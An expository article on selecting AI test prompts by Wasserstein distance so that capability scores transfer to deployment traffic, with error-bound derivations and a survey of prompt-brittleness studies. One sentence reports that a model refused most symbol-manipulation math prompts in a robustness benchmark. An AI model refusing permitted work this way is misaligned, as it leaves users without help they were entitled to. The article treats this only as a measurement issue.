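# Choosing AI test prompts by Wasserstein distance so that capability scores hold for deployment traffic

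## The problem: a test score that must stand for deployment traffic

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a limited set of prompts, grades the answers and reports a score, which developers and customers then read as a forecast of how well the model will handle its users' requests. The forecast can be wrong even when the grading is perfect, because the test prompts may differ from those requests. One proposal for choosing better prompts comes from economics and political science, where researchers must decide which schools or villages to run a trial in. Evaluators would pick the test set closest to the expected traffic as measured by the Wasserstein distance, a quantity from the mathematics of moving mass from place to place.

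Suppose a company's assistant receives several million requests a month, and the company can grade only 500 answers. Short questions of about 100 words make up 70 percent of the requests, and the model succeeds on 90 percent of them. The other 30 percent run to about 500 words, mostly pasted text, and the model succeeds on half of those. The true success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78 percent. An evaluator who splits the 500 test prompts evenly between short and long should expect a score of 70 percent. The standard error with 500 answers is just under two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap. Grading 50,000 prompts with the same even split would not reduce the expected gap.

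If requests differ only in being short or long, the test score is easy to correct by weighting the short and long scores by their shares of deployment traffic. Reweighting gets harder when requests differ in hundreds of ways, and it fails when some requests are unlike anything in the test.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result found on the tested units holds for the units one cares about. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, trace the question to a 1957 paper by Campbell and propose measuring external validity by the error in predicting results for new populations. In the example, that error is eight points.

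The prompts that users send to the deployed model follow the *deployment distribution*, Q. The evaluator chooses from a *candidate pool*, P, the prompts available when the test is designed, and runs the model on a *selected set*, S, of K prompts, where K is 500. A prompt's *covariates*, X, are what the evaluator knows about it before testing, such as its topic, language and length. An *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together, can also be a covariate.

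Drawing the 500 prompts at random from the company's logs would solve most of the problem, and few methods work better when it is possible. But a product that has not launched has no logs, privacy rules may forbid the use of existing logs, and many real requests have no answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. So evaluators tend to use prompts that somebody wrote or collected for another purpose.

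*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows how far test prompts can be from ordinary use. It compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The average similarity of sentence embeddings was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. A gap is expected, because nobody built these benchmarks to resemble everyday traffic. The paper notes that its measurements don't show how far the benchmarks are from the malicious part of the traffic, which is the part that matters for claims about catastrophic risk.

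NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which ExecutiveGov summarizes as performance over a broader population of similar questions. Neither is the success rate on Q unless users happen to send questions like those in the benchmark.

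Some organizations build tests around their own traffic. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company platform with in-house benchmarks stratified by its Russian-language requests. Language models calibrated against human annotators grade the open-ended answers. The paper advises recalibrating the graders when the method is reused elsewhere, and limits its quantitative claims to Russian and English.

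### Where the idea comes from

In the literature on field experiments, a *site* is a place, such as a school or village, where a researcher can run a trial. Many experimenters think choosing sites at random would give the best external validity, but sites have to agree to take part. Evaluators of the US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 approached 200 training sites, and 16 eventually agreed.

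*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015), which recounts that episode, measures the effect of such selection using data from Opower, a company that mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. By February 2013, Opower had tested the mailings in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used household data from the first ten sites, 508,000 households spread around the country, to predict the average energy saving in the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences between the populations. The predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. Press reports based on the early sites had put the saving at around 2 percent, so the error was between a fifth and a third of that figure.

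The early sites were unusual because utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the program sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. Allcott does not call these choices mistakes, since starting with the most responsive customers makes sense for a utility with limited capacity. But extrapolating from ten replications was misleading even though the randomization within each site was sound, and Allcott doubts that even all 111 would allow an unbiased forecast for the whole country.

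If some sites mislead, a researcher can try to choose better ones. Dehejia and colleagues had over 100 replications of one natural experiment on family size, from censuses around the world, and asked which single country and year would give the smallest squared prediction error for all the others. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, turned the choice into a Bayesian decision problem. They began with prior beliefs about the effect of mobile-banking training along hundreds of migration routes in South Asia, then looked for the routes where a trial would most improve later decisions about all of them. The best routes were fairly typical ones. A trial on one randomly chosen route brought almost no benefit, and a naive extrapolation from the routes with the largest expected effects could leave people worse off than no new trial at all.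 (A vendor who tests a model on the prompts it handles best is making the second of these mistakes.)

Egami and Lee used a different method, synthetic purposive sampling, which selects diverse sites so that a weighted average of them comes close to each site left out, according to NJ ACTS's workshop announcement *Designing Multi-Site Studies for External Validity* (2026). In *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024) instead predicted the effect at each omitted site from the nearest selected site alone. They proved that when effects may vary a lot between sites, this approach minimizes the worst-case loss from wrong policy decisions among all nonrandom choices of sites. In their example, a survey experiment with room for six of 15 European countries, the nearest-neighbor forecast for the United Kingdom comes from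 France, while the synthetic purposive sampling forecast is a blend with a weight of 0.74 on the Netherlands and small weights on Germany and the Czech Republic.

The version most relevant to prompts is *Where to Experiment?* by Bouyamourn, a political scientist and statistician at Princeton, first posted in November 2025 and revised in September 2026. Bouyamourn selects sites so that the distribution of their covariates is as close as possible, in Wasserstein distance, to that of the population where the policy will apply, because this distance is part of an upper bound on the estimate's error. In the November 2025 paper's simulations, the method beat random sampling only when the covariates explained more than about half of the variation in treatment effects.

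### From sites to prompts

Bouyamourn's applications are schools in Tennessee and villages in Morocco, and the step to language models requires a translation.

| Field experiment | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Site, such as a school or a village | Test prompt |
| Sites open to the researcher | Candidate pool, P |
| Sites where the trial runs | Selected set, S, of size K |
| Site covariates, such as income or enrollment | Prompt covariates, X, such as topic, length or embedding |
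| Treatment effect at a site | Response function, f: a model's expected score on a prompt, or the expected difference between two models |
| Chance variation among the people in the trial | Random model outputs and imperfect grading, with variance σ² (the estimation error) |
| Places where the policy will apply | Deployment distribution, Q |
| Site features missing from the data | Unobserved moderators, U, such as the earlier turns of a conversation |

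The closest analog of a treatment effect is the difference between two models' scores, which a company needs when deciding whether to replace an old model with a new one. A person in a trial either receives the treatment or does not, so researchers must compare groups of different people, which may differ by chance. But an evaluator can give both models the same prompt and subtract one score from the other, which cancels the part of the prompt's difficulty that both models share. Averaging twenty runs of each model on the prompt reduces the noise further. Neither step reduces the gap between S and Q, so a precise difference on 500 test prompts may not hold for deployment traffic.

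AI evaluations also typically use many more prompts than field studies have sites. A field researcher may have six sites, and a random draw of six can be badly unrepresentative, which is much of the reason for optimizing the choice. A random draw of 500 prompts is much less likely to be that unrepresentative. So when an evaluator can sample at random from real traffic, the case for optimizing the selection is weaker than it is for field sites. It depends on the evaluator being able to run very few prompts, or on the prompt pool differing from the traffic.

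An exact copy of a user's request can score differently in the evaluation and in deployment. The company may put different standing instructions in front of the user's text, connect the model to a search tool, or update the model after the test. Montiel Olea and colleagues describe the same problem in policy trials. A policy's effect at a site during a trial may differ from its effect there after the policy has expanded, so they enter each such site in their model twice.

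### The 1-Wasserstein distance

The mathematics behind Wasserstein distance began in 1781, when the French scientist Gaspard Monge asked how to move piles of dirt into given structures at the lowest cost. Leonid Kantorovich rediscovered the problem in 1938 and restated it in terms of probability. According to *An Econometrician's Guide to Optimal Transport* (Galichon and Henry, 2026), he also defined the distance itself, which was later misattributed to Wasserstein. Computer scientists often call it the earth mover's distance.

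We can picture the deployment distribution as sand spread over a map of possible prompts, deep where requests are common. The test set is the same amount of sand in K equal heaps. A *transport plan* specifies how much sand moves from each point of the first arrangement to each point of the second. The *1-Wasserstein distance*, W1, is the average distance the sand travels under the plan that makes this average smallest.

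In symbols, let Q place probability qᵢ at the point xᵢ, let S place probability sⱼ at the point yⱼ, and let γᵢⱼ be the amount that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. Then

W1(Q, S) = min over γ of Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖,

where every γᵢⱼ is zero or more, the amounts leaving xᵢ add up to qᵢ, and the amounts arriving at yⱼ add up to sⱼ. The bars stand for the distance between two points.

The company from the opening example has two points on a line. Measure length in hundreds of words, so that short requests sit at 1 and long ones at 5. The traffic has weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the evenly split test has 0.5 and 0.5. The cheapest plan is this one:

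| Traffic | To short test prompts | To long test prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Long requests | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The optimal plan leaves 0.5 of the mass at the short end and 0.3 at the long end. The remaining 0.2 must move 4 units, because the short test prompts can take only 0.5. So W1 = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, an average distance of 80 words. A plan that sent half of each kind of request to each kind of test prompt would move 0.5 of the mass 4 units, for an average distance of 2 units. A test with 350 short prompts and 150 long ones would match the traffic and reduce W1 to zero.

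In this example, scores fall by ten points for every extra hundred words, and multiplying ten by 0.8 gives the eight-point error. In general, such a product is an upper bound on the error.

The distance depends on how far apart the points are as well as on the shares. If the long requests had been 2,100 words, the same mismatch of 0.2 would have had to move 20 units, and W1 would have been 4. Galichon and Henry contrast W1 with total variation distance, a common alternative that depends only on how much probability is misplaced. Total variation distance is 0.2 in both cases. The extra information in W1 helps an evaluator if the distance between prompts is related to how a model scores on them.

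### What puts the transfer in doubt

Benchmark prompts are rarely a random sample. People write them to be difficult, to be easy to grade, or to probe one particular danger. Selecting prompts by covariates can correct a skew in topic or length, which the evaluator can see, but not a skew in something the covariates miss. That kind of skew seems to have persisted with the Opower sites, where Allcott found signs of selection on site features that the data did not record.

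Embeddings also have far more dimensions than the data on a school. The European survey example used eight covariates per country, while a sentence embedding commonly has several hundred coordinates. Even with a handful of covariates, Montiel Olea and colleagues found no obviously best way to weight them, and they note that the choice of sites is sensitive to the weights. In hundreds of dimensions, 500 prompts may also leave most of the traffic far from the nearest test prompt.

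Traffic also changes. The evaluator selects S before the model is in use, with last month's requests or a guess in place of Q, and people may then bring new kinds of work to the product because the new model is better. Bouyamourn's remedy is to choose a set that holds up under the worst shift within a given distance ρ, the shift radius, of the planning data. Someone still has to choose ρ and, in the revised version, specify the directions in which the population might move.

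## How the distance bounds the error

W1 limits the forecast error whenever scores change gradually from prompt to prompt, and the proof is short.

### From a transport plan to a bound

We assume for now that there is no measurement noise, so the evaluator knows the model's expected score f on every test prompt. The true deployment score is the average of f over the traffic, A(Q) = Σᵢ qᵢ f(xᵢ). The test score is the average over the selected prompts, A(S) = Σⱼ sⱼ f(yⱼ). If all K prompts count equally, every sⱼ is 1/K. The forecast error is A(Q) − A(S).

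The two averages run over different prompts, so we can't subtract them term by term. A transport plan solves this by pairing requests with test prompts. The amounts γᵢⱼ leaving xᵢ add up to qᵢ, so A(Q) equals Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ f(xᵢ). The amounts arriving at yⱼ add up to sⱼ, so A(S) equals Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ f(yⱼ). Subtracting gives

A(Q) − A(S) = Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(yⱼ)).

The error is now an average of score differences, each between a request and a test prompt that stands in for it.

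Next comes the assumption that f is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of prompts. A sum is never larger in size than the sum of its terms' sizes, so

|A(Q) − A(S)| ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ |f(xᵢ) − f(yⱼ)| ≤ L Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖.

The right-hand side is L times the cost of the plan, and the argument works for any plan, good or bad. The company's wasteful plan, with an average distance of 2 units, gives a correct but loose bound of 20 points. The cheapest plan gives the tightest bound, and its cost is W1 by definition:

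|A(Q) − A(S)| ≤ L · W1(Q, S).

Machine-learning researchers use the same inequality to bound how much a trained model's average loss can change when its inputs change. In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital whose imaging model was updated on scans from another hospital's newer scanners. The hospital needs to know whether the updated model still works on its own patients. Their answer includes a "covariate shift penalty", which is at most a Lipschitz constant times the W1 distance between the two sets of inputs.

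### Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality

The argument above is the easy half of a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality:

W1(Q, S) = max over g of (average of g over Q − average of g over S),

where g ranges over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Setting L = 1 in the bound shows that no such g can have a gap larger than W1. The harder half is that some g reaches it.

Galichon and Henry present the general form of this duality theorem in terms of loading and unloading costs. A haulier might offer to move the sand for a loading fee at each starting point and an unloading fee at each destination, promising that the two fees together will never exceed the distance between the points. The total bill then can't exceed the cost of the cheapest plan, because the fees for each move in that plan are at most the distance. Kantorovich proved that the highest bill possible under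 this promise equals that cost. When the cost of moving is a distance, the best unloading fee is minus the loading fee at the same point, and the loading fee is a function with Lipschitz constant 1, which gives the formula above.

In the company example, g can be the length of the prompt, up to sign. The average test prompt has 300 words and the average request has 220, and the difference of 80 words equals the W1 distance from the previous section. This also proves that the plan in that section had the smallest possible average distance. No plan can have an average distance smaller than the gap for any permitted g, so a plan and a function with the same value must both be optimal.

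The hard half of the theorem means that the bound can't be improved without knowing more about f. For any traffic and test set, some response function with constant L has an error of exactly L · W1 (unless that function would need scores below zero or above 100 percent). So picking S to minimize W1 minimizes the worst error over all response functions that change no faster than L. In the November 2025 version of the paper on choosing field sites, Bouyamourn relates this to balanced sampling, in which survey statisticians pick a sample whose averages match the population's on a few known variables. Minimizing W1 balances the sample on every sufficiently smooth function of the covariates at once, though usually only approximately.

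### Adding measurement noise

The evaluator never sees A(S) itself, because model outputs vary and grading is imperfect. Call the measured test score m, and suppose that it is right on average, so that its expected value is A(S), with variance σ². The total error splits into two parts:

A(Q) − m = (A(Q) − A(S)) + (A(S) − m).

Squaring this and taking the expectation leaves three terms. The first part is a fixed number, the bias, and contributes its square. The second part contributes σ². The cross term is twice the bias times the expected value of A(S) − m, which is zero. Hence the mean squared error is

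MSE = (A(Q) − A(S))² + σ² ≤ L² · W1(Q, S)² + σ².

This is Bouyamourn's bound for a known Q, which means that the evaluator knows how the covariates are distributed in deployment.

With an even split of 500 prompts and one run each, the company's estimate has a bias of 8 points and a σ of about 1.8, so its root-mean-square error is 8.2 points. Running each prompt four times would halve σ but reduce the error only to 8.1 points.

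The usual standard error of a benchmark score treats the questions as a random sample, so it includes the variation from which questions were drawn. This σ² excludes that variation because S is a fixed list, and any mismatch between S and the traffic counts as bias. Adding prompts reduces σ, but it reduces W1 only if the new prompts resemble requests that the test had underrepresented.

The proof doesn't require every prompt to count equally. If the company reweights its short and long scores to match the traffic, the sⱼ change and W1 falls to zero with the same 500 prompts. An evaluator who can choose the weights can match every request to its nearest test prompt, and W1 is then the average distance between a request and its nearest prompt. Montiel Olea and colleagues choose sites by solving a *k-median problem*, which minimizes this same average if the possible difference between two sites'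 effects is proportional to the distance between them. Bouyamourn gives all selected sites the same weight, so each must represent an equal share of the population, even if some members of that share are closer to another selected site.

### Features that the covariates miss

Let u stand for a prompt's unobserved moderators, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, and let the expected score be f(x, u). The Lipschitz condition now covers both kinds of feature:

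|f(x, u) − f(x′, u′)| ≤ L (‖x − x′‖ + ‖u − u′‖).

The earlier proof still works when W1 is measured over the covariates and hidden features together. But the evaluator can't compute that joint distance, because the data don't include the hidden features, u. Bouyamourn splits the distance into a part that the evaluator can compute and a remainder, η.

To do this, take the cheapest plan for the covariates alone, and call it γ*. It matches requests at xᵢ with test prompts at yⱼ. The requests at xᵢ have some distribution of hidden features, written Q(U|xᵢ), and the test prompts at yⱼ have another, S(U|yⱼ). For each matched pair, find the cheapest way to move the first distribution onto the second. The average of these costs, weighted by how much mass the plan moves between the pair, is

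η = Σᵢ Σⱼ γ*ᵢⱼ · W1(Q(U|xᵢ), S(U|yⱼ)).

Together the two stages make a complete transport plan for covariates and hidden features, and it costs W1(Q_X, S_X) + η, where the subscript X marks the distributions of the covariates alone. The cheapest joint plan can't cost more than this one. So

MSE ≤ L² (W1(Q_X, S_X) + η)² + σ².

This is the bound in the revised version of September 2026. The bound in the November 2025 version looks almost the same, except that it uses the observed population of sites instead of a separate deployment population. But that version defines η differently, by comparing the hidden features of the population with those of the selected sites at each covariate value in the population.

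The older η can be undefined because K test prompts have at most K different covariate values. If a user sends a 137-word request and no test prompt has exactly that length, the evaluator has no 137-word test prompts whose hidden features can be compared with the request's. With embeddings, hardly any request coincides exactly with a test prompt, so the older η is undefined for nearly all of the traffic. The revised definition compares each request with the test prompts that the plan matches to it, and those always exist.

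The new definition also changes what η measures. According to the 2025 version, η is zero when the covariates completely determine the hidden features, but under the new definition it can be positive even then. Suppose formality is a hidden feature and longer requests are always more formal. Matching a short request to a long test prompt then changes the formality as well as the length, and η includes the change in formality.

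The older proof left out the distance between hidden features. It relied on a lemma that if the same rule links hidden features to covariates in two distributions, the joint distributions are exactly as far apart as the covariate distributions. The lemma fails when all the traffic is at x = 0, the whole test is at x = 1, and u always equals x. The covariates are then 1 unit apart, but the joint distance is 2. The revised proof doesn't use the lemma. An evaluator who knows that x determines u can leave u out and treat f as a function of x alone, though perhaps with a larger L (here up to twice as large).

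The optimal plan for the covariates also need not be unique. Galichon and Henry note that optimal plans often aren't, and their uniqueness theorem does not apply when the quantity being minimized is average distance. Suppose half the requests have 100 words and half have 200, while half the test prompts have 200 words and half have 300. One plan moves every request up by 100 words. Another leaves the 200-word requests where they are and moves the 100-word requests up by 200. Both plans move requests by an average of 100 words, or 1 unit.

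Let u be 0 for a request that opens a conversation and 1 for a follow-up. If the shorter requests and test prompts are all openings and the longer ones are all follow-ups, the first plan pairs only requests and prompts with the same u, so η is 0. The second plan pairs only those with different u, so η is 1. The bound is valid for either plan, so the smaller η is the one to use, but an evaluator without data on u can't tell which plan has it.

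Because η is unknown, Bouyamourn treats it as a sensitivity parameter, a quantity the researcher varies to see how much the conclusion depends on it. η has the same units as W1, so a value of 1 means that differences in hidden features could matter as much as one more unit of distance in the covariates.

### What the bound assumes

The Lipschitz condition rules out sudden jumps in f. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of requests correctly until the pasted text exceeds its input limit, and then fails every time. If the test prompts are one word under the limit and the requests are one word over it, the distance between the two distributions is tiny, but the forecast is wrong by 90 points. For any finite list of prompts with different covariates, some L is large enough to make the inequality true, but it may be so large that the bound exceeds 100 points and excludes no possible error. The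 next section considers whether L is small enough to be useful for language models.

Even in ordinary machine learning, L is hard to find. Anjidani and colleagues call the global constant computationally intractable because it is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. They instead measure the slope at a set of held-out examples and use a high percentile, such as the 99th. Their guarantee holds only if this substitute is at least as large as the true constant, and they can't confirm that from the held-out examples.

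If f is the difference between two models' scores, its Lipschitz constant can be as large as the sum of the two models' constants. The error bound on the difference may then be twice as wide as the bound on either score. But the two models may score poorly on the same prompts, which would make the true constant for the difference much smaller. An evaluator would need data from both models to show this.

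The bound also requires f to be the same in the test and in deployment. Anjidani and colleagues similarly assume that the rule linking inputs to correct labels stays the same while the mix of inputs changes. If the company adds a search tool after the test, f can change, and the forecast can be badly wrong even when W1 is zero. The evaluator can then use L · W1 + δ as a bound on the bias, but only if f changes by at most a known δ points on any prompt.

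Montiel Olea and colleagues start from a weaker assumption that allows for this kind of change. For every pair of sites, the researcher sets a limit on the difference between their treatment effects. The limit can be proportional to the distance between the sites' covariates, as in the Lipschitz condition. But it can also be positive for two sites with identical covariates, or for the same site during a trial and after the policy has expanded. The limits are the same in both directions, so they don't reflect a belief that effects usually shrink when a program grows. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest unequal limits for that purpose and leave open how far their results would still hold.

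A third assumption is that the measurement procedure does not depend on which prompts the evaluator chose. Bouyamourn requires that people be assigned to treatment independently of how sites are selected. The cross term in the mean squared error vanished only because the measured score was right on average for the selected set. Suppose a model succeeds on 70 percent of attempts at each of 1,000 prompts. An evaluator runs every prompt once, keeps 500 that the model answered correctly, and reports the scores from that same run. The reported score is 100 percent, even if the 500 prompts match the traffic perfectly. Running the chosen prompts again and reporting the new scores would remove this bias and give about 70 percent.

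The inequality holds for any fixed list of prompts, including one that the evaluator picked by hand, because the proof makes no assumption about how the prompts were chosen. Anjidani and colleagues assume random samples in order to estimate the loss and the distance from finite data, but their inequality between the two full populations doesn't depend on sampling.

Without random sampling, however, the evaluator has to know L and η. If the company could draw its 500 prompts at random from deployment traffic, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and the evaluator would not need to know how smoothly scores vary or which features are missing from the data. A random draw balances all features on average, including hidden ones. Nothing ensures this balance in a hand-picked set, so the bound holds there only because η can be as large as necessary.

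### A worked case

Suppose expected scores change by at most 5 points per unit of distance, so L = 0.05. The test set is 1.8 units from the traffic, the evaluator allows 1 unit for hidden features, and σ is 2 points. The bias is then at most 0.05 × (1.8 + 1) = 0.14. The mean squared error is at most 0.14² + 0.02² = 0.02, so the root mean squared error is at most about 0.14, or 14 points.

If the model scores 70 percent on this test, the evaluator has to allow for 14 points of bias and about 4 points of noise (twice σ) in either direction, so the true deployment score could be anywhere from 52 to 88 percent. A company that needs a success rate of at least 60 percent could not conclude that the model is good enough.

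The next table changes one quantity at a time, with L fixed at 0.05.

| Change | W1 | η | σ, in points | Largest bias, in points | Root-mean-square bound, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Half the noise | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Half the distance | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Perfect match on covariates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 |
| No hidden differences | 1.8 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9.2 |
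| Larger hidden differences | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 19.1 |

Choosing prompts that halve the distance lowers the bound by more than four points, while halving the noise lowers it by a tenth of a point and takes about four times as many runs. But even a perfect match on the covariates leaves a bound of 5.4 points as long as η is 1, so an evaluator who wants a bound of 5 points or less would have to record more features of the prompts.

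The values of W1 and L depend on the units. Measuring length in tens of words instead of hundreds makes W1 ten times larger and L ten times smaller, but their product stays the same. A W1 of 1.8 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself, and two evaluators who use different embeddings can't compare their distances directly.

### An average score or a profile of scores

If a company plans to use the model for short questions and send long documents to human staff, it needs a profile, meaning an estimate of f for each type of request, as well as an overall average. Each estimate in the profile has to be accurate, because errors on different types of request can cancel only in the average.

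The company from the opening example could test the model on 500 prompts of 220 words each, the average length of its requests. If the success rate falls steadily by ten points per hundred words, the test score is 78 percent, exactly the true average. But the result is a poor profile because it predicts 78 percent for every request, which is 12 points too low for the short ones and 28 points too high for the long ones.

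The usual measure of error for a profile squares the error for each request and then averages over the traffic. In the study of treatment effects it goes by the name of precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects. To bound it, predict the score on each request from the test prompts that a transport plan matches with it. The Lipschitz condition limits the error of this prediction to L times the average distance to those prompts. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the squared error is at most L² times the average squared distance. Averaging over all requests gives L² times the plan's cost with every distance squared. The square root of the smallest such cost is the *2-Wasserstein distance*, W2:

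W2(Q, S)² = min over γ of Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

Without noise or hidden features, the mean squared error of the profile is at most L² · W2². Bouyamourn's 2025 version adds terms for both, as it does for the average, with a second η that has the same problem of missing covariate values. The noise term is usually much larger for a profile than for an average, because random errors on 500 prompts largely cancel when averaged, while a prediction based on one run of one prompt carries that run's full error.

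W1 and W2 can favor different test sets. Suppose that 90 percent of requests are routine, and the other 10 percent are specialist requests 9 units away. The first candidate test consists only of routine prompts that match the routine traffic exactly. The second has both kinds in the right proportions, but every prompt is 1 unit off in the same direction. With L = 0.05 again, the bounds are:

| Test set | W1 | Bound on the average score | W2 | Root-mean-square bound on the profile |
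|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine prompts only | 0.9 | 4.5 points | 2.8 | 14 points |
| Both kinds, each 1 unit off | 1 | 5 points | 1 | 5 points |

An evaluator who needs only the average has a slight reason to prefer the routine test. That test would be a bad choice for a profile, because the predicted score on specialist requests could be wrong by 45 points. W1 never exceeds W2, so a small W2 limits the error in both the average and the profile, but choosing a test by W2 may make the average somewhat less accurate in order to cover rare requests.

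In Bouyamourn's simulations, which selected five sites from 30 candidates with two covariates, the two distances led to fairly similar choices. The differences grew with the number of covariates, and the sets chosen by W2 were more spread out.

### Smaller bounds and smaller errors

The test with 500 prompts of 220 words each also shows that a set with a larger bound can have a smaller error. Its W1 distance from the traffic is 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 1.68, more than twice the even split's 0.8. The 220-word test has a bound of 16.8 points and an actual error of zero, while the even split has a bound of 8 points and an actual error of 8 points. The 220-word prompts are longer than the short requests and shorter than the long ones, and the resulting errors cancel because success falls in a straight line as prompts get longer.

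An evaluator who didn't know that the relationship was a straight line would have had no reason to expect this. If success stayed at 90 percent up to 300 words and then fell to 50 percent at 500, the 220-word test would give 90 percent, 12 points above the true average. The even split would still be wrong by 8 points. Both bounds would double, because success would now fall by 20 points per hundred words. Minimizing W1 limits the error under the worst response function, but another choice of prompts can have a smaller error under the model's actual response function.

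Features that don't affect the score can also loosen the bound. If an embedding reflects spelling style and the model does equally well with British and American spelling, a mismatch in spelling increases W1 but leaves the error unchanged. An evaluator who then swaps prompts to fix the spelling may reduce the total distance while worsening the match on a feature that does affect the score, such as length.

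We therefore need experiments to find out how often smaller distances go with smaller errors. Anjidani and colleagues built a score from a covariate-shift measure and a measure of how much two models' outputs differ. The score correlated strongly with the actual change in performance on synthetic data and image benchmarks. Since the score combines the two measures, the correlation doesn't show how well the distance would predict errors on its own.

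## Whether scores vary smoothly between similar prompts

The bound L · W1 is useful only if L is small, but a single pair of similar prompts with very different scores can make L large, even if scores vary gently everywhere else. Suppose a model succeeds on one prompt 10 percent of the time and on another 90 percent of the time, and the two prompts are 0.2 apart. The Lipschitz condition requires that 0.8 ≤ 0.2 × L, so L is at least 4. For a test set only 0.25 from the traffic, the error bound is then at least 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 100 points, which is uninformative because two scores can never differ by more than that.

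### Outcomes and success rates

The bound requires the expected score on each prompt, f, to vary smoothly, but it doesn't require this of individual graded answers. Each answer is scored 1 or 0, so if a model passes one prompt and fails another 0.01 away, the slope between them is 100. The model may even pass and fail the same prompt on consecutive runs. If a model succeeds 70 percent of the time on every prompt of some kind, f is constant across those prompts, although the outcomes differ on 42 percent of pairs.

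Measuring f requires running each prompt repeatedly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation among a model's answers to one question from the variation in expected score between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, Wang used about 1,000 answers per question from each model, enough to estimate a success rate to within about three points. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) collected 25 responses to each wording of each request. It attributes about 39 percent of the variation in responses to what the user wanted, 16 percent to the wording and 46 percent to randomness. These shares describe variation in the responses, not in their correctness, but they suggest that random variation can easily be mistaken for an effect of wording.

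Most studies of wording collect one answer per prompt, often at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, its expected score on that text is 0 or 1, so f must jump somewhere between a prompt the model passes and one it fails. The evaluator can get a smoother function by averaging over all the wordings that share the same covariates. This function gives the success rate for a kind of request, and wording becomes one of the hidden features that η has to cover.

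### Rewordings that change the score

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and used a second model to discard rewordings that changed the correct answer, which left about 20 rewordings per problem. Eight open-weight models then answered every version once, at temperature 0. Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of the grade-school math problems as originally worded, but only 38.2 percent in every wording, and 99.2 percent in at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one wording was on average 74.7 percentage points higher than the share solved in every wording.

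That gap exaggerates the roughness of f. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of answering each of 21 wordings correctly would get all 21 right on only about a third of problems, even though its success rate is the same for every wording. But the failures weren't pure chance, because largely the same rewordings lowered accuracy the most across the eight models.

The net change in accuracy matters more than the number of flips when forecasting an average score, because flips in opposite directions cancel. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured net changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points of accuracy three of the models it tested lost under the most harmful change of each type.

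| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little net harm to two of these models, though GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read. But *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions. Typos are more worrying for an evaluator, since users make them and benchmark authors mostly don't. They still affect newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average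 of 14.7 points in thinking mode, more than in standard mode.

Heavier reformatting widens the gaps between models' scores. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, a high-school math competition. Accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4, 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about half for two open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost 52 percent, but mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Refusals are still failures for the user, so f does drop on those prompts, but they don't show that the model couldn't do the math.

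Changing the numbers in a problem can also lower scores. *VAR-MATH* (2025) found relative drops of up to 28.1 percent for frontier models on AIME problems with altered values. But its metric gives credit only when a model solves every variant, which inflates the drop, just as using the worst case did for rewordings. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs would do, then altered the inputs. GPT-5.2's accuracy started at 99 percent and fell by about a fifth, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall.

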